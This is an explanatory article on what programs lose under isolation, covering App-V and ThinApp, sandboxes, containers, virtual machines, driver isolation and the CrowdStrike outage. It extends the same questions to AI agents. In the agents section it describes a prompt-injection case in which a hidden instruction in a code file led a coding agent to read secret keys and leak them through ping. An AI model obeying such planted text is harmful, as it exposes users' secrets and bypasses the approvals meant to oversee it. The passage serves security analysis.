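# What software loses when it is isolated: drivers, deep system integration and AI agents that need broad access

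## What isolation is and what programs need from an operating system

Isolation means running a program so that it can reach only part of the machine, its data and the network. Engineers isolate programs to limit the damage that mistakes or hostile code could do. Isolation also keeps programs from conflicting, for instance when two of them need different versions of the same component. Every isolation mechanism enforces a boundary between what a program can reach and what it cannot.

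Most programs depend on files, settings, hardware and other programs, and the operating system supplies or guards nearly all of these. If isolation cuts off too much of this access, a program stops working. Some programs, such as those that install their own device drivers, cannot be isolated in certain ways. The same difficulty now arises for AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with software tools over many steps, because much of their usefulness comes from access to people's files, accounts and networks.

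### How a program saves a file

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the hardware and what every program may do. Word processors, browsers and games run outside it as user programs, and the processor enforces this separation by switching between two modes. A program in user mode that tries to command the disk directly triggers an exception, and the operating system will probably kill it (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2019, *Mechanism*, a chapter of their operating-systems textbook). Code in kernel mode has no such limits. User programs are restricted because a file system's permission checks would be useless if any program could bypass them and read the whole disk.

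When someone presses Save in a text editor, the editor has the text in its own memory but cannot write it to the disk itself. It therefore makes a system call, a request for the kernel to perform a specific operation. The editor puts the number of the call and its details in agreed locations, then executes a trap instruction, which switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps into the kernel in a single step. The editor cannot choose where the jump lands, because the kernel gave the processor a table of entry points when the machine started, and a program supplies only the number of the service it needs. Otherwise, a program could skip a permission check by jumping to the code just after it. The kernel checks the details, does the work and returns control to the editor in user mode. Most operating systems offer a few hundred such calls; early Unix had around twenty.

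Saving a file takes several system calls. The editor first calls "open", and the kernel checks whether it may have the file. On Unix-like systems, nine permission bits record whether a file's owner, the members of a group and everybody else may read, write or execute it, according to *Interlude* (2021), the same textbook's chapter on files. If the check succeeds, the kernel returns a small number that identifies the open file. The editor then calls "write" and "close". A careful editor writes the new version under a temporary name, forces it onto the disk and only then renames it over the old one, so that a crash leaves either the complete old file or the complete new one. Without the forced write, the file system would keep the data in memory for perhaps 5 or 30 seconds before sending it to the disk.

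These permissions belong to users, and programs inherit them. An editor can open any file that the person who started it can open, and so can a game or a malicious email attachment. Much of the isolation on desktop computers is meant to limit this access.

The device driver sits below the file system and is the code that lets the operating system control a particular piece of hardware. *I/O Devices* (2019), another chapter of the textbook, describes how a driver works with a simple disk. The driver waits until the disk is free, hands over the data, issues a command and waits for the disk to finish. During that last wait, the kernel usually runs other programs until the disk sends a signal called an interrupt. Neither the editor nor the file system needs code specific to that kind of disk.

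The chapter cites older studies in which drivers made up over 70% of the Linux kernel's code. It describes them as a primary contributor to kernel crashes, partly because people other than full-time kernel developers often write them. Microsoft's *User mode and kernel mode* explains that Windows gives each application a private region of memory, so one application's crash leaves the others running. Some Windows drivers also run in user mode, but many run in kernel mode, where all code shares a single region of memory. A faulty driver there can overwrite the operating system's data, and a driver that crashes stops the whole machine.

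Background services are programs that run without a window and do work for the system or for other programs, such as printing, synchronizing folders or scanning files for viruses. When the editor closes its file, a backup service may copy it and a virus scanner may inspect it, with no action from the editor.

A program needs deep integration when it must modify parts of the system that other programs share, or load code into them. A virus scanner needs it to intercept the file operations of every other program, whereas a text editor uses the kernel, the driver and the services without changing them.

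### Four forms of isolation

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. It also observes that a system that only isolates its users gives them no more than separate private computers would. Practical isolation therefore also needs controlled ways through the wall. The four common forms of isolation put the wall in different places.

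Application virtualization runs a program without installing it in the usual way, on a layer that redirects its file and settings changes to a private copy. Microsoft's App-V is one example. Its layer also covers the registry, the shared database where Windows programs keep settings. According to Microsoft's *Application publishing and client interaction*, when a virtualized program reads a setting, the layer looks first in the program's own private changes, then in the settings that came with the package, and finally in the real registry, and returns the first value it finds. The program behaves as though it were installed, but its changes go to the private copy, so the shared registry stays the same. A few settings, including the administrator's policies, bypass the layer, so the program always reads the real ones.

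Redirection contains a program's changes much better than it limits the program's access. MSIX, a Microsoft packaging format that also redirects files and settings, runs an app as an ordinary Windows process. Desktop programs converted to MSIX run by default at what Microsoft calls "full trust", and Microsoft's *MSIX containerization overview* states that such an app can still reach most system resources directly.

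A sandbox is a restricted environment that the operating system enforces on a program and every process it starts. It refuses access that application virtualization would redirect. MSIX has a stricter setting, AppContainer, which sandboxes a process and its children so that they get only explicitly granted resources. Apple requires a sandbox for apps in the Mac App Store, and according to its *App Sandbox*, developers must request resources through "entitlements". The Eclectic Light Company's *sandboxes* (2026) gives the example of an image editor, which would be useless if completely isolated because people expect it to open and save pictures in their own folders. Its entitlements therefore give it access to files that the user selects. Apple's *Protecting user data with App Sandbox* lists loading kernel extensions, configuring network settings and terminating other apps among the activities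 that remain restricted. On Linux, a program can also sandbox itself using Landlock. Salaün's *Landlock* (2026) explains that any process can use it to give up file and network rights without an administrator's help.

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a separate view of files, processes and network. In announcing its container security guide, the US standards agency NIST (2017) defined containers as operating-system virtualization combined with software packaging. The program's system calls still go to the same kernel that other programs on the machine use. A container therefore has no kernel of its own to load a driver into, and a flaw in the shared kernel endangers every container on the machine. Microsoft also speaks of MSIX "containers", and Apple calls a sandboxed app's private folder a "container", but neither is a container in this sense.

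A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, running on a real one. In Saltzer and Schroeder's version, a hardware register holds the start and length of the memory a program may use. The processor checks every memory reference against this register, and only a supervisor program can change it. With separate storage, input and output as well, each user has what looks like a whole machine, only slower. In current systems the supervisor is called a hypervisor. A file saved inside a virtual machine passes through that machine's kernel and driver to a simulated disk, which is often one large file on the real machine, called the host. If that driver crashes, the virtual machine stops but the host keeps running.

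| Form | Where the boundary lies | What the program still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Application virtualization | Between the program and the files and settings it would change | Kernel, drivers, services, and most files and settings for reading |
| Sandbox | Around a program and its child processes | Kernel, drivers, and whatever files and services the rules allow |
| Container | Around a package of files and a group of processes | Kernel, drivers, and any folders or networks the operator connects |
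| Virtual machine | Around a simulated computer | Physical hardware, the hypervisor, and any folders or networks the operator connects |

The form of isolation determines how hard it is for a program to break through the boundary, but what the program can do without breaking through depends on the access people grant it. With a network connection and the password to someone's email account, a program in a virtual machine can delete that person's mail as easily as a program with no isolation.

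### Least privilege, missing access and excess access

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit if someone suspects misuse. They compared it to the military rule of "need-to-know". They offered it and seven other design principles as warning signs rather than absolute laws, so a design that violates one deserves careful review.

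A boundary can depart from least privilege in two ways. It can deny access that a task needs (missing access), so the task loses function. It can also allow access that the task does not need (excess access), which creates avoidable risk.

A program that makes a printed calendar from holiday photographs needs four resources: the photo folder, the fonts, a folder for the result and the printer. Its sandbox allows the first three, along with the Documents folder, the camera and the network. The sandbox is too tight because it blocks the printer, and too loose because it allows three resources the program does not need. Making it uniformly tighter or looser would fix only one of these problems. These counts are a simplification, because unneeded access to the Documents folder may matter far more than unneeded access to the camera, or far less.

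People also notice one fault sooner than the other. Saltzer and Schroeder made a related point in arguing that systems should deny access by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to cause a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a mechanism that blocks access tends to allow it, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The calendar's owner will complain about the printer on the first day, but nobody will complain about the Documents folder until something goes wrong. That difference alone is likely to make boundaries drift towards allowing too much access.

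Removing both faults requires a boundary fine enough to separate what the task needs from what it does not, and someone who knows those needs before the program runs. Both requirements are easy to meet for a calendar maker.

### What an AI agent adds

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as an AI model that repeatedly calls tools in a loop to complete a task a user has stated in ordinary language. A tool is an operation the model can request, such as searching email, running a command or writing a file. For example, an agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary might search the mailbox, retrieve several messages and write a text file.

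The model only produces text. An ordinary program called the harness reads that text, runs the commands and tool calls it contains, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. The kernel treats the harness like any other user program that makes system calls, so developers can run coding agents in the same sandboxes as other software.

Some tools come with the harness, and others from MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. It may run on the user's machine or elsewhere, and it can give an agent access to a company's database or a project-tracking system.

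Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow someone else's instructions. In one of the 11 attacks that Christodorescu and colleagues examine, an instruction hidden in a code file caused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read secret keys from a settings file. It then leaked them through the address lookup triggered by "ping", a command for testing network connections. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could send data out but not for ping, and this excess access went unnoticed until someone exploited it.

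An agent's needs are also harder to list in advance. An app developer can declare permissions at installation because the app has a fixed purpose, but what an agent needs depends on the request. To comment on an issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, an agent only needs to open that issue and write in the comment box. If it is then asked to summarize the issue, it may find that the issue depends on another and have to read that one too.

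A boundary can block ordinary software from whatever it does not need without impairing it. But when a program's job is to change something that others share, a boundary that fully protects the shared thing stops the program from doing its job. Do agents face the same limit, or do they lose function in isolation mainly because nobody has yet built the right controlled ways through the boundary?

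## Why drivers and deep integration defeat application virtualization

Makers of application virtualization products listed the programs their products could not handle and usually gave the reasons. The fullest records are for two Windows products, App-V and ThinApp. Microsoft's App-V began as SoftGrid, which Microsoft acquired when it bought Softricity in 2006. ThinApp was for many years a product of VMware, which is best known for virtual machines.

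In both products, only processes running inside the package's "virtual environment" see its private copies of files and settings. The kernel, the file manager and all other programs see the computer's real files and settings, and this difference causes most of the failures.

### How a package records an installation

An ordinary installer copies files into several folders and writes settings to the registry. It may also register services, file types and menu entries. Whoever makes the package has to find all these changes. With ThinApp 4.0, the packager scans a computer's files and registry, installs the program and scans again (VMware, 2008). The differences go into the package, which can be a single executable file.

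VMware recommends packaging a program on a computer that has nothing installed but Windows, because installers skip files that are already there. For example, many programs need Microsoft's .NET libraries. If the packager's computer already has them, the package will leave them out, and the program will fail on any computer that lacks them.

App-V's packaging tool, the Sequencer, monitors a program's installation. The packager then starts the program and tries its main functions so that the Sequencer can work out the minimum content the program needs to run, according to Microsoft's *Planning the Application Virtualization Sequencer Implementation*. The finished package holds the program's files, its registry settings and a list of shortcuts and file types for Windows to register. Microsoft says the Sequencer also writes a report listing any drivers it left out, so it can detect a driver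 but not package it. Microsoft's *Problem Notification and Automated Best Practices in the App-V 4.6 SP1 Sequencer* says that the version 4.6 report also covered COM+ components and shell extensions, which cause trouble too.

### How the layer answers a running program

Suppose a packaged photo editor tries to open a file in its own program folder. The folder does not exist on the real disk because nobody has installed the editor on that computer. The virtualization layer intercepts the call and supplies the file from the package, so the editor runs as if it were installed.

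The layer handles registry calls the same way, checking the program's private changes first. According to Microsoft's *App-V 5*, an article on the virtual registry, if the program deletes a setting, the layer marks it as deleted in the private copy. The program then no longer sees the setting, even though the original is still there.

Packagers can choose how much of the real computer the program sees. ThinApp has three modes for folders and parts of the registry:

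- In Merged mode, the program reads and changes the computer's own copy.
- In WriteCopy mode, it reads the computer's copy, but its changes go to a private folder.
- In Full mode, it sees only what is in the package and the private folder.

By default, people can save to their real desktop and documents folders, while most other changes to the hard disk go to the private folder. Deleting that folder returns the program to its original state.

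The layer does this only for certain processes. Microsoft's *Server Application Virtualization Overview* explains that, in the desktop version of App-V at the time, a process ran inside the virtual environment only if an App-V program had started it or its parent process was already inside. By default, ThinApp also keeps the child processes of a packaged program inside its virtual environment.

The App-V client relies partly on its own kernel driver, which Windows loads like any other. ThinApp runs in user mode, which VMware presented as an advantage because people could run packaged programs on a hotel computer where they weren't allowed to install software. Neither product gives a packaged program its own kernel.

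### Where redirection stops working

When Windows loads a kernel driver, it reads the file from the real disk and adds the code to the kernel that all programs share. The driver then runs below the virtualization layer, with the kernel's full privileges. The layer could keep a private copy of the driver's file, but the kernel would not load it from there. Keeping a driver private to one application would require a separate kernel, such as the one in a virtual machine.

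By default, ThinApp stops packaged programs from starting kernel drivers. A VMware setting lifts this restriction, but the driver file must still be on the real disk. Ivanti's *Special features and limitations of ThinApp* gives the rule of thumb that ThinApp cannot virtualize an application that requires kernel-mode operations.

VMware and Ivanti both note that ODBC drivers do work. ODBC (Open Database Connectivity) is a standard way for programs to use databases, and its drivers translate a program's requests for a particular database rather than control hardware. They run in user mode as libraries that the program loads, so the layer can supply them from the package like any other file.

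A packaged program cannot supply a device driver, but VMware states that it has full access to any driver already on the computer. An administrator can therefore often get around the problem by installing the driver separately.

Ivanti's rule also does not cover every failure. A program that needs kernel mode will fail, but one that runs entirely in user mode may fail too, for the reasons below.

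Windows starts some background services when the computer boots, before anyone opens a program. It finds them through entries in the real registry. A packaged service has its entries in the package's registry instead, and Microsoft notes that the normal Windows service manager cannot find it there. The service can start only once its virtual environment exists.

Virtualized applications can run in the background. Microsoft's *Creating and managing App-V virtualized applications* confirms that a package can include a Windows service if the packager installs it while the Sequencer is monitoring. But according to VMware's instructions for the Apache web server, a packaged Apache can start at boot only if its service is registered outside the package. The packager deletes the service's entries from the package and writes new ones outside it that point to the packaged program.

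When someone right-clicks a file in Windows, the menu may offer to compress it with WinZip. That entry comes from a shell extension, a library that WinZip installs and the file manager, Windows Explorer, loads into its own process. When WinZip runs from a virtualized package, Explorer is still outside that package. It looks in the real registry and doesn't find the extension, so the menu entry doesn't appear. WinZip can still compress files from its own window.

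Microsoft's *Candidates for Virtualization*, a 2009 table of unsuitable programs, uses WinZip as its example of a program that adds extensions to Windows Explorer. It explains that supporting these extensions would require giving Explorer access to the virtual environment. Microsoft later added this access, and Explorer can now load extensions from an App-V package if the administrator publishes the package to every user of the computer, and if the program, the Sequencer and the client are all 32-bit or all 64-bit. Explorer keeps the extension loaded, so a package update has to wait until the user signs out.

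The original failure was therefore a missing interface, meaning that the software lost a service only because the isolation layer had no way to provide it. ThinApp still had this limitation when VMware's *ThinApp User's Guide* (2014) warned that packaged programs could not add specific entries to Explorer's menus.

**COM+ components.** The Component Object Model (COM) lets Windows programs use components of other programs, and COM+ adds services for business software, such as transactions and message queues. App-V can record ordinary COM components because their registration is static. The Sequencer has nothing fixed to record for COM+ components because Windows generates them at run time, not during installation, according to Microsoft's article *App-V*. The 2009 table gives BizTalk, a Microsoft server product, as an example.

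That explanation may be incomplete. The same article describes a related product, Server App-V, whose Sequencer did capture COM+ components. It registered them with the host normally, without isolating them. The desktop product's difficulty seems to come partly from isolation and partly from what its designers chose to support. The article also describes using scripts to install the components outside a desktop package, which worked in three of four attempts.

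Antivirus software often needs a kernel driver to intercept other programs' file operations. Even without a driver, it would have to act on files outside its own package. Suppose a simple virus checker with no driver runs in ThinApp's WriteCopy mode. It can read the computer's files and recognize an infected one. But when it tries to delete that file, ThinApp only marks the file as deleted in the checker's private folder. The checker no longer sees the file, but every other program can still open it.

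WindowBlinds, a theming program, changes the appearance of title bars, buttons and other controls throughout Windows. The makers' lists do not mention it, but ThinApp would restrict any theming program that relies on "global hooks", which add a program's library to every process on the computer so that the library can intercept messages such as key presses and mouse clicks. According to VMware, a hook works only if the library is on the real disk and Windows itself loads it. ThinApp ignores packaged programs' requests to install global hooks, so a packaged theming program that relies on them could restyle only its own windows.

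Antivirus and theming programs both have to change something outside the isolation boundary to do their jobs. An interface that let a virus checker delete real files would make the checker useful again, but would also expose those files to the checker's mistakes.

### A scanner program, part by part

Many programs fail only in part. Consider a program for an office document scanner, with four components:

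- a viewer for scanned pages
- a settings file
- a background service that opens the viewer when someone presses the scanner's button
- a kernel driver that operates the scanner

An administrator packages the program with App-V and delivers it to a computer that does not have the scanner's driver.

The viewer works because the layer supplies its files from the package. It can open previously scanned pages and save them to the user's documents folder.

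The settings file works too. If the user changes the scanning resolution from 300 to 600 dots per inch, the layer saves the change in a private copy of the file and uses that copy the next time the viewer starts.

The package includes the background service, which can run once the virtual environment has started. But Windows does not start the service at boot, so it cannot open the viewer for someone who uses the scanner before then. Even when running, it cannot detect the button without a driver.

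The driver fails completely. The Sequencer left it out of the package and listed it in the report, and the new computer's kernel has no code for this scanner. The viewer opens normally but cannot find a scanner.

Most of this program runs inside the package, but it cannot scan until the administrator installs the driver on the host, where the viewer can use it. Even then, the button does nothing until someone opens the viewer.

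Adobe Acrobat worked only partially when virtualized. VMware explains that a packaged copy could open, edit and save PDF files. Acrobat normally also installs a printer driver that lets any program create a PDF by "printing" to it, but other programs could not use that feature from the package.

### What the makers ruled out

Customers often asked Microsoft for a list of programs that SoftGrid could virtualize. Microsoft could not test every program, so its *List of Applications That Can Be Virtualized* instead describes the characteristics that prevent full virtualization. The table below compares that list with Microsoft's 2009 table for App-V 4.5 and VMware's two ThinApp guides.

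| What the program needs or does | SoftGrid | App-V 4.5 (2009) | ThinApp 4.0 (2008) and 5.1 (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel or system-level driver | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Service that starts at boot | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Not listed |
| Shell extension | Not listed | Unsuitable | Reduced functions |
| COM+ | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Not listed |
| Antivirus protection | Not listed | Unsuitable, as an example of a boot-time service | Unsuitable |
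| Global hook | Not listed | Not listed | ThinApp ignores the request |
| License tied to the computer | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Not listed |
| Package larger than 4 GB | Not listed | Unsuitable | No size limit |

The lists are only a rough guide to what is technically possible. Microsoft's 2009 category "Not a Candidate" included programs that would cost more to virtualize than the company would gain, and a program type missing from a list may still fail when virtualized.

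Some entries are unrelated to deep integration. Microsoft Flight Simulator X exceeded App-V 4.5's 4-gigabyte package limit, which App-V 5 removed. Packages are meant to run on many computers, which conflicts with licenses tied to one computer's hardware. SoftGrid also could not virtualize MAPI, an interface programs use to work with email, but ThinApp 5.1 supported it on Windows 7 and 8.

The restrictions on drivers have lasted longer. Drivers appear in all of these lists, and App-V still omits them from its packages. The two ThinApp guides are six years apart, yet both rule out kernel-mode drivers, scanner and printer drivers, antivirus software, personal firewalls and some VPN clients, which connect a computer to a private network.

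### How many programs fail

VMware claimed in 2009 that ThinApp could package about 90 to 95% of applications. A ThinApp book published by Packt gives a normal "out of the box" success rate of 60 to 80%. Both figures could be right if VMware counted programs that worked only after adjustments.

VMware's percentage does not show which programs the company counted or what it meant by success. The scanner program might count as a success because its viewer opens, or as a failure because it cannot scan. The figure also cannot predict the result for a particular organization, because failures cluster in certain kinds of software. A design office with many specialized devices might do much worse than a company that mainly uses word processors and databases. The figure does not measure security either. ThinApp gives packaged programs normal network access, so a program can work perfectly in its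 package and still have much more access than it needs.

Organizations have to test their own programs. In *Applications Suitable for Virtualizing in Microsoft Application Virtualization (App-V)*, Microsoft support engineer Timon explained that Microsoft had no list of approved applications because testing every outside program would leave the App-V team no time for anything else.

In *M.A.D. Day 2024*, a Microsoft engineer who posts as SGERN (2024) reports more recent figures from Microsoft's investigations with some of its business customers. In App-V, 80 to 90% of applications worked without further changes to the package. In the newer MSIX format, only about 30% did, though extra work raised that figure. The samples came from particular customers, so these rates don't describe Windows software in general.

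Businesses often use App-V to package add-ins for Microsoft Office, then start the installed copy of Office inside the App-V environment, where it can find them. MSIX could not do this, which was one reason Microsoft decided in November 2024 to drop its plan to remove the App-V client from Windows in 2026.

Microsoft now supports only part of App-V. The client built into Windows and the Sequencer remain available and receive bug and security fixes, with no end date of their own, but they will not gain new features, as BornCity's *App-V no longer "deprecated"* (2024) reported from Microsoft's support policy. Support for the older standalone clients and the servers that managed and distributed packages ended on April 14, 2026. Organizations that used those servers can keep their existing packages, as Numecent's *App-V Full Infrastructure is End of Life. Now What?* (2026) points out, but they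 need another way to distribute them.

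## Which losses can be repaired, and what the repair costs

WinZip lost its menu entry because an interface was missing, and Microsoft repaired the loss by building one. The virus checker that could delete files only in its private folder is harder to fix, because its job requires an outside effect, meaning a change to something beyond the boundary. A boundary that lets the checker delete files outside its folder cannot also protect those files from it.

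A loss comes from a missing interface if engineers could, in principle, add services to the isolation layer that let the program do its whole job while the boundary still protects everything it protects now.

Engineers can still limit a program's effects outside its isolated environment. For example, they might let the virus checker quarantine files but not erase them, so that people could undo its mistakes. But the checker could quarantine a file that somebody needs right away.

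### Four programs

**A printer driver** translates pages into commands for one model of printer. It needs access to the printer but not kernel privileges. Herder, Bos and Tanenbaum use it as an example of code that could run as a separate process with few privileges in *A Lightweight Method for Building Reliable OS Despite Unreliable Device Drivers*. A bug in that process might stop the printing, but it could not overwrite the kernel's data. An interface to the printer would restore almost everything the driver loses when isolated, although a faulty driver could still waste paper.

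**A VPN client** built into a browser encrypts only the browser's traffic, and everything it needs could run inside the browser's boundary. A client that covers the whole computer must redirect other programs' traffic. *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (Neil Watkiss of the security company Sophos, 2024) describes a driver that does this by intercepting network address lookups. When a lookup is for a protected company application, the driver answers with the address of an encrypted tunnel and sends the traffic through it. This case is mixed. An operating system could offer an interface that replaces Sophos's kernel driver, but the client would still have an effect outside its own boundary, because it would decide where other programs' traffic goes.

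**A whole-disk backup tool** only needs to read the disk, so read-only access can prevent it from altering anything. It also needs a view of the disk that doesn't change during copying, which Windows provides through a snapshot service. The data could even be kept partly secret from the tool if a trusted component encrypted each block before handing it over. The tool would then store a copy it couldn't read, but would lose features that depend on the content, such as effective compression. The only obstacles to making a backup in isolation are therefore missing interfaces. Restoring one is an outside effect because it overwrites the disk, and a tool that restores the wrong copy destroys newer work.

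**A theming program** exists to change other programs' windows, which is an outside effect. Windows could narrow that effect by accepting a list of colors and shapes instead of letting the program load its library into every process. This would stop a faulty theme from crashing other programs or reading their keystrokes, but a theme with white text on white buttons would still make those programs unusable.

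### Installing the driver on the host

The simplest repair is to install the driver or service on the host and isolate the rest of the program. The office scanner's packaged viewer can work this way, and so can a packaged Apache server whose service the packager registers outside the package. Containers use graphics processors in the same way. The administrator installs the kernel driver on the host, and the container holds the program and the matching user-mode libraries.

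This repair fully restores the function, but it leaves the riskiest part of the program outside the boundary. The computer's users must trust the driver as much as before. The isolated program can also now send requests to code in the kernel. If the driver mishandles a malformed request, a hostile program can exploit the mistake to cross the boundary.

Kernel drivers can terminate any process, including the specially protected processes of security products. Attackers exploit this ability, and Watkiss calls the technique common in malware campaigns.

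Needing a driver on the host also means that a program can no longer run on a computer where people are not allowed to install anything, and that someone has to keep the driver's version matched to the package.

### Containing the driver itself

One way to make drivers less dangerous is to leave them in the kernel but limit what they can damage. *Improving the Reliability of Commodity Operating Systems* (Swift, Bershad and Levy, 2005) describes Nooks, a system that does this for Linux.

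A driver under Nooks keeps the kernel's processor privileges but can write to only a limited part of the kernel's memory. When the driver needs to change a kernel record, Nooks copies the record into the driver's area, lets the driver change the copy, checks what it can, and copies the result back. If the driver tries to write anywhere else, the processor raises an exception. Nooks then releases the memory and locks the driver was holding and restarts the driver.

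To test this, Swift and colleagues inserted bugs into drivers and other kernel extensions. Nooks recovered from 99% of the faults that would otherwise have crashed Linux. It also eliminated nearly 60% of the failures in which an extension misbehaved without crashing the system. Seven of the eight extensions ran unmodified, and the eighth needed changes to 13 lines of code.

Each crossing between the driver and the kernel takes time, so the cost depended on how often the two communicated. Swift and colleagues measured it on a 1.7 GHz Pentium 4 computer:

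| Task | Isolated part | Crossings per second | Speed compared with plain Linux | Processor use without and with Nooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing an MP3 file | Sound driver | 150 | 100% | 4.8%, 4.6% |
| Receiving a stream of data | Network driver | 10,961 | 97% | 39.7%, 57.8% |
| Sending a stream of data | Network driver | 58,373 | 97% | 38.8%, 81.8% |
| Unpacking and compiling Linux | File system | 26,979 | 89% | 88.7%, 88.1% |
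| Serving complex web pages | Network driver | 1,960 | 97% | 90.5%, 92.6% |
| Serving simple web pages | Web server in the kernel | 61,183 | 44% | 96.6%, 96.8% |

Sending data slowed by only 3%, but it took twice as much processor work, which the speed column doesn't show. The web server in the last row had no spare processor capacity, and its output fell from over 15,000 pages a second to about 6,000. Its developers had put it in the kernel so that it could use the kernel's resources directly, and isolation brought back the overhead they had avoided.

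Swift and colleagues designed Nooks for "mistakes, not abuse". It helps with a badly written scanner driver, but a malicious one could evade it, for instance by altering the tables that control access to memory.

### Moving drivers into user mode

MINIX 3, a research operating system from the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, runs each driver outside the kernel as a user-mode process with its own private memory. *Roadmap to a Failure-Resilient Operating System* (Herder, Bos and colleagues, 2007) describes a kernel with fewer than 4,000 lines of executable code.

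When a program reads a file, its request goes to a file server, which is a user-mode process. The file server requests the data from the disk driver. The driver cannot control the disk directly, so it calls the kernel to write to the disk's control ports. Each driver comes with a file that lists the device memory, ports and interrupts it may use and the other processes it may contact. The system applies these limits before the driver starts.

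Another process, the "reincarnation server", watches the drivers and restarts any that crash or stop responding. Herder and colleagues tested it by downloading a 512-megabyte file while killing the network driver every four seconds. Every download finished, and the interruptions slowed the downloads by 8%.

Moving the drivers to user mode made MINIX 3 about 5 to 10% slower than MINIX 2, which kept its drivers in the kernel. In a 2006 talk, Herder put the slowdown at about 6% for typical applications and 9% for work with files and disks. These figures probably understate the slowdown, because nobody had tuned MINIX 2 for speed. Herder and colleagues expected a somewhat larger gap against Linux.

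The recovery also had limits. Herder and colleagues acknowledge that killing a driver by hand causes a cleaner failure than most real bugs do. Replacing a crashed component with a fresh copy also helps only if the component can restart without its earlier state. The server that tracks running programs could not, so its crash would seriously disrupt all of them.

Apple brought user-mode drivers to ordinary computers with DriverKit, released with macOS Catalina in 2019. A DriverKit driver runs as a separate process, and Apple's code in the kernel performs the privileged operations for it. If the driver crashes, the kernel keeps running. A developer needs Apple's permission, in the form of an entitlement, and can write drivers only for the kinds of device for which DriverKit already provides an interface.

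Users of a system like MINIX 3 or macOS no longer have to trust every hardware maker's code with the whole machine. They have to trust the kernel, the component that grants each driver its access, and whoever decides what that access should be.

### Handing a device to a virtual machine

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it can load a driver without changing the host's kernel. The driver still needs a real device to control, which an administrator can assign to the virtual machine through device passthrough.

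The danger comes from direct memory access. To move data quickly, many devices read and write the computer's memory themselves, at addresses the driver gives them. The processor does not check these transfers, so a driver in a virtual machine could make a network card write to the host's memory. MINIX 3 had the same weakness in 2007, when Herder and colleagues were still waiting for suitable hardware to fix it.

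That hardware is the IOMMU (input-output memory management unit), which sits between the devices and the memory and checks every transfer against a table. The hypervisor fills in the table for the network card so that the card can reach only the memory of its own virtual machine. If the driver gives the card an address outside that memory, the IOMMU blocks the transfer.

Passthrough is fast because data moves between the device and the virtual machine without the hypervisor handling each piece. In the simple case, though, only one virtual machine can use the device at a time, and the host cannot use it in the meantime. Some devices can present themselves as several separate devices so that more than one virtual machine can use them. The IOMMU cannot always separate neighboring devices, and the administrator then has to assign them all together.

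The host's users must trust the hypervisor, the IOMMU and the device. Some devices store their own software, which a hostile driver might replace. The altered device could cause harm after the administrator returns it to the host.

All four parts of the office scanner's program would work in a virtual machine. USB devices are easy to support because the hypervisor can forward their messages.

Running a program in a virtual machine with its own kernel lets its driver load, but this does not help if the program's job is to change the host. A VPN client in a virtual machine redirects only that machine's traffic, and a virus scanner there intercepts only the file operations inside it.

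### Granting one object through a broker

Many programs need only a particular file that the boundary hides, not hardware. Giving them the whole documents folder would solve this, but it would grant far more access than they need. A broker grants less access. It is a trusted component outside the boundary that performs selected actions for the isolated program.

Flatpak, a system for packaging Linux desktop programs, runs programs in sandboxes and calls its brokers portals. When a photo editor in a Flatpak sandbox needs to open a picture, it sends a request to the file portal, which shows the user a file chooser. The chooser belongs to the portal, so it can list all the user's files without revealing the list to the editor. When the user picks a picture, the portal makes that one file available inside the sandbox for the editor to open.

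Choosing the file also grants access to it, so the user does not have to answer a separate permission prompt. The file dialogs of sandboxed Mac apps work on the same principle.

This works well when a person chooses each object, but badly when the program has to find things for itself. A video project may refer to 200 clips in a dozen folders, and choosing the project file does not give the editing program access to the clips. The user can grant access to a whole folder instead, but the program can then again reach some files it doesn't need. Many Flatpak programs still request access to the entire home folder, partly for this reason.

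A broker also cannot check how a program uses an object after granting access to it. If the photo editor has permission to save over a picture, it can replace the picture with garbage, although the damage is limited to that file.

The broker needs all the access that it grants in small pieces, so a flaw in it could expose everything. It can also break software that depends on the direct access it replaces. For example, apps in Windows AppContainer sandboxes reach the clipboard through another process. A product that monitors what people paste may therefore miss these apps' activity, according to Nuix's *Event rule attributes*.

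### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

Security software for business computers needs both kernel access and the ability to change things outside itself. With kernel access, a faulty update can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update for Falcon, its product for detecting and stopping attacks. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they relied on.

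CrowdStrike's Falcon had a driver in the Windows kernel. The driver read its detection rules from separate data files so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks without replacing the driver. One type of rule could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the code that supplied them provided only 20. This did no harm for months because no rule used the 21st, but the July 19 update contained one that did. When the driver tried to read the missing item, it went past the end of the list into invalid memory. Because the driver ran in the kernel, the error stopped the whole computer, whereas in user mode it would normally have ended only one process.

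CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not help the computers that had already received it. Windows loaded Falcon so early in startup that many computers crashed again before they could download the fix, according to *Microsoft changes Windows in attempt to prevent next CrowdStrike-style catastrophe*. Administrators had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the faulty file, often by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed its recovery key.

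Tony Anscombe of ESET, a competing security company, told CIO Dive that the severity would probably have been very different if Falcon's process had been running in user mode. CrowdStrike also made the problem worse by sending the update to all its customers at once, which left no small first group in which to notice the crashes. Watkiss argues that every security product needs gradual updates, whether or not it has its own kernel drivers, because each update changes how the system behaves.

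### Why security products were in the kernel

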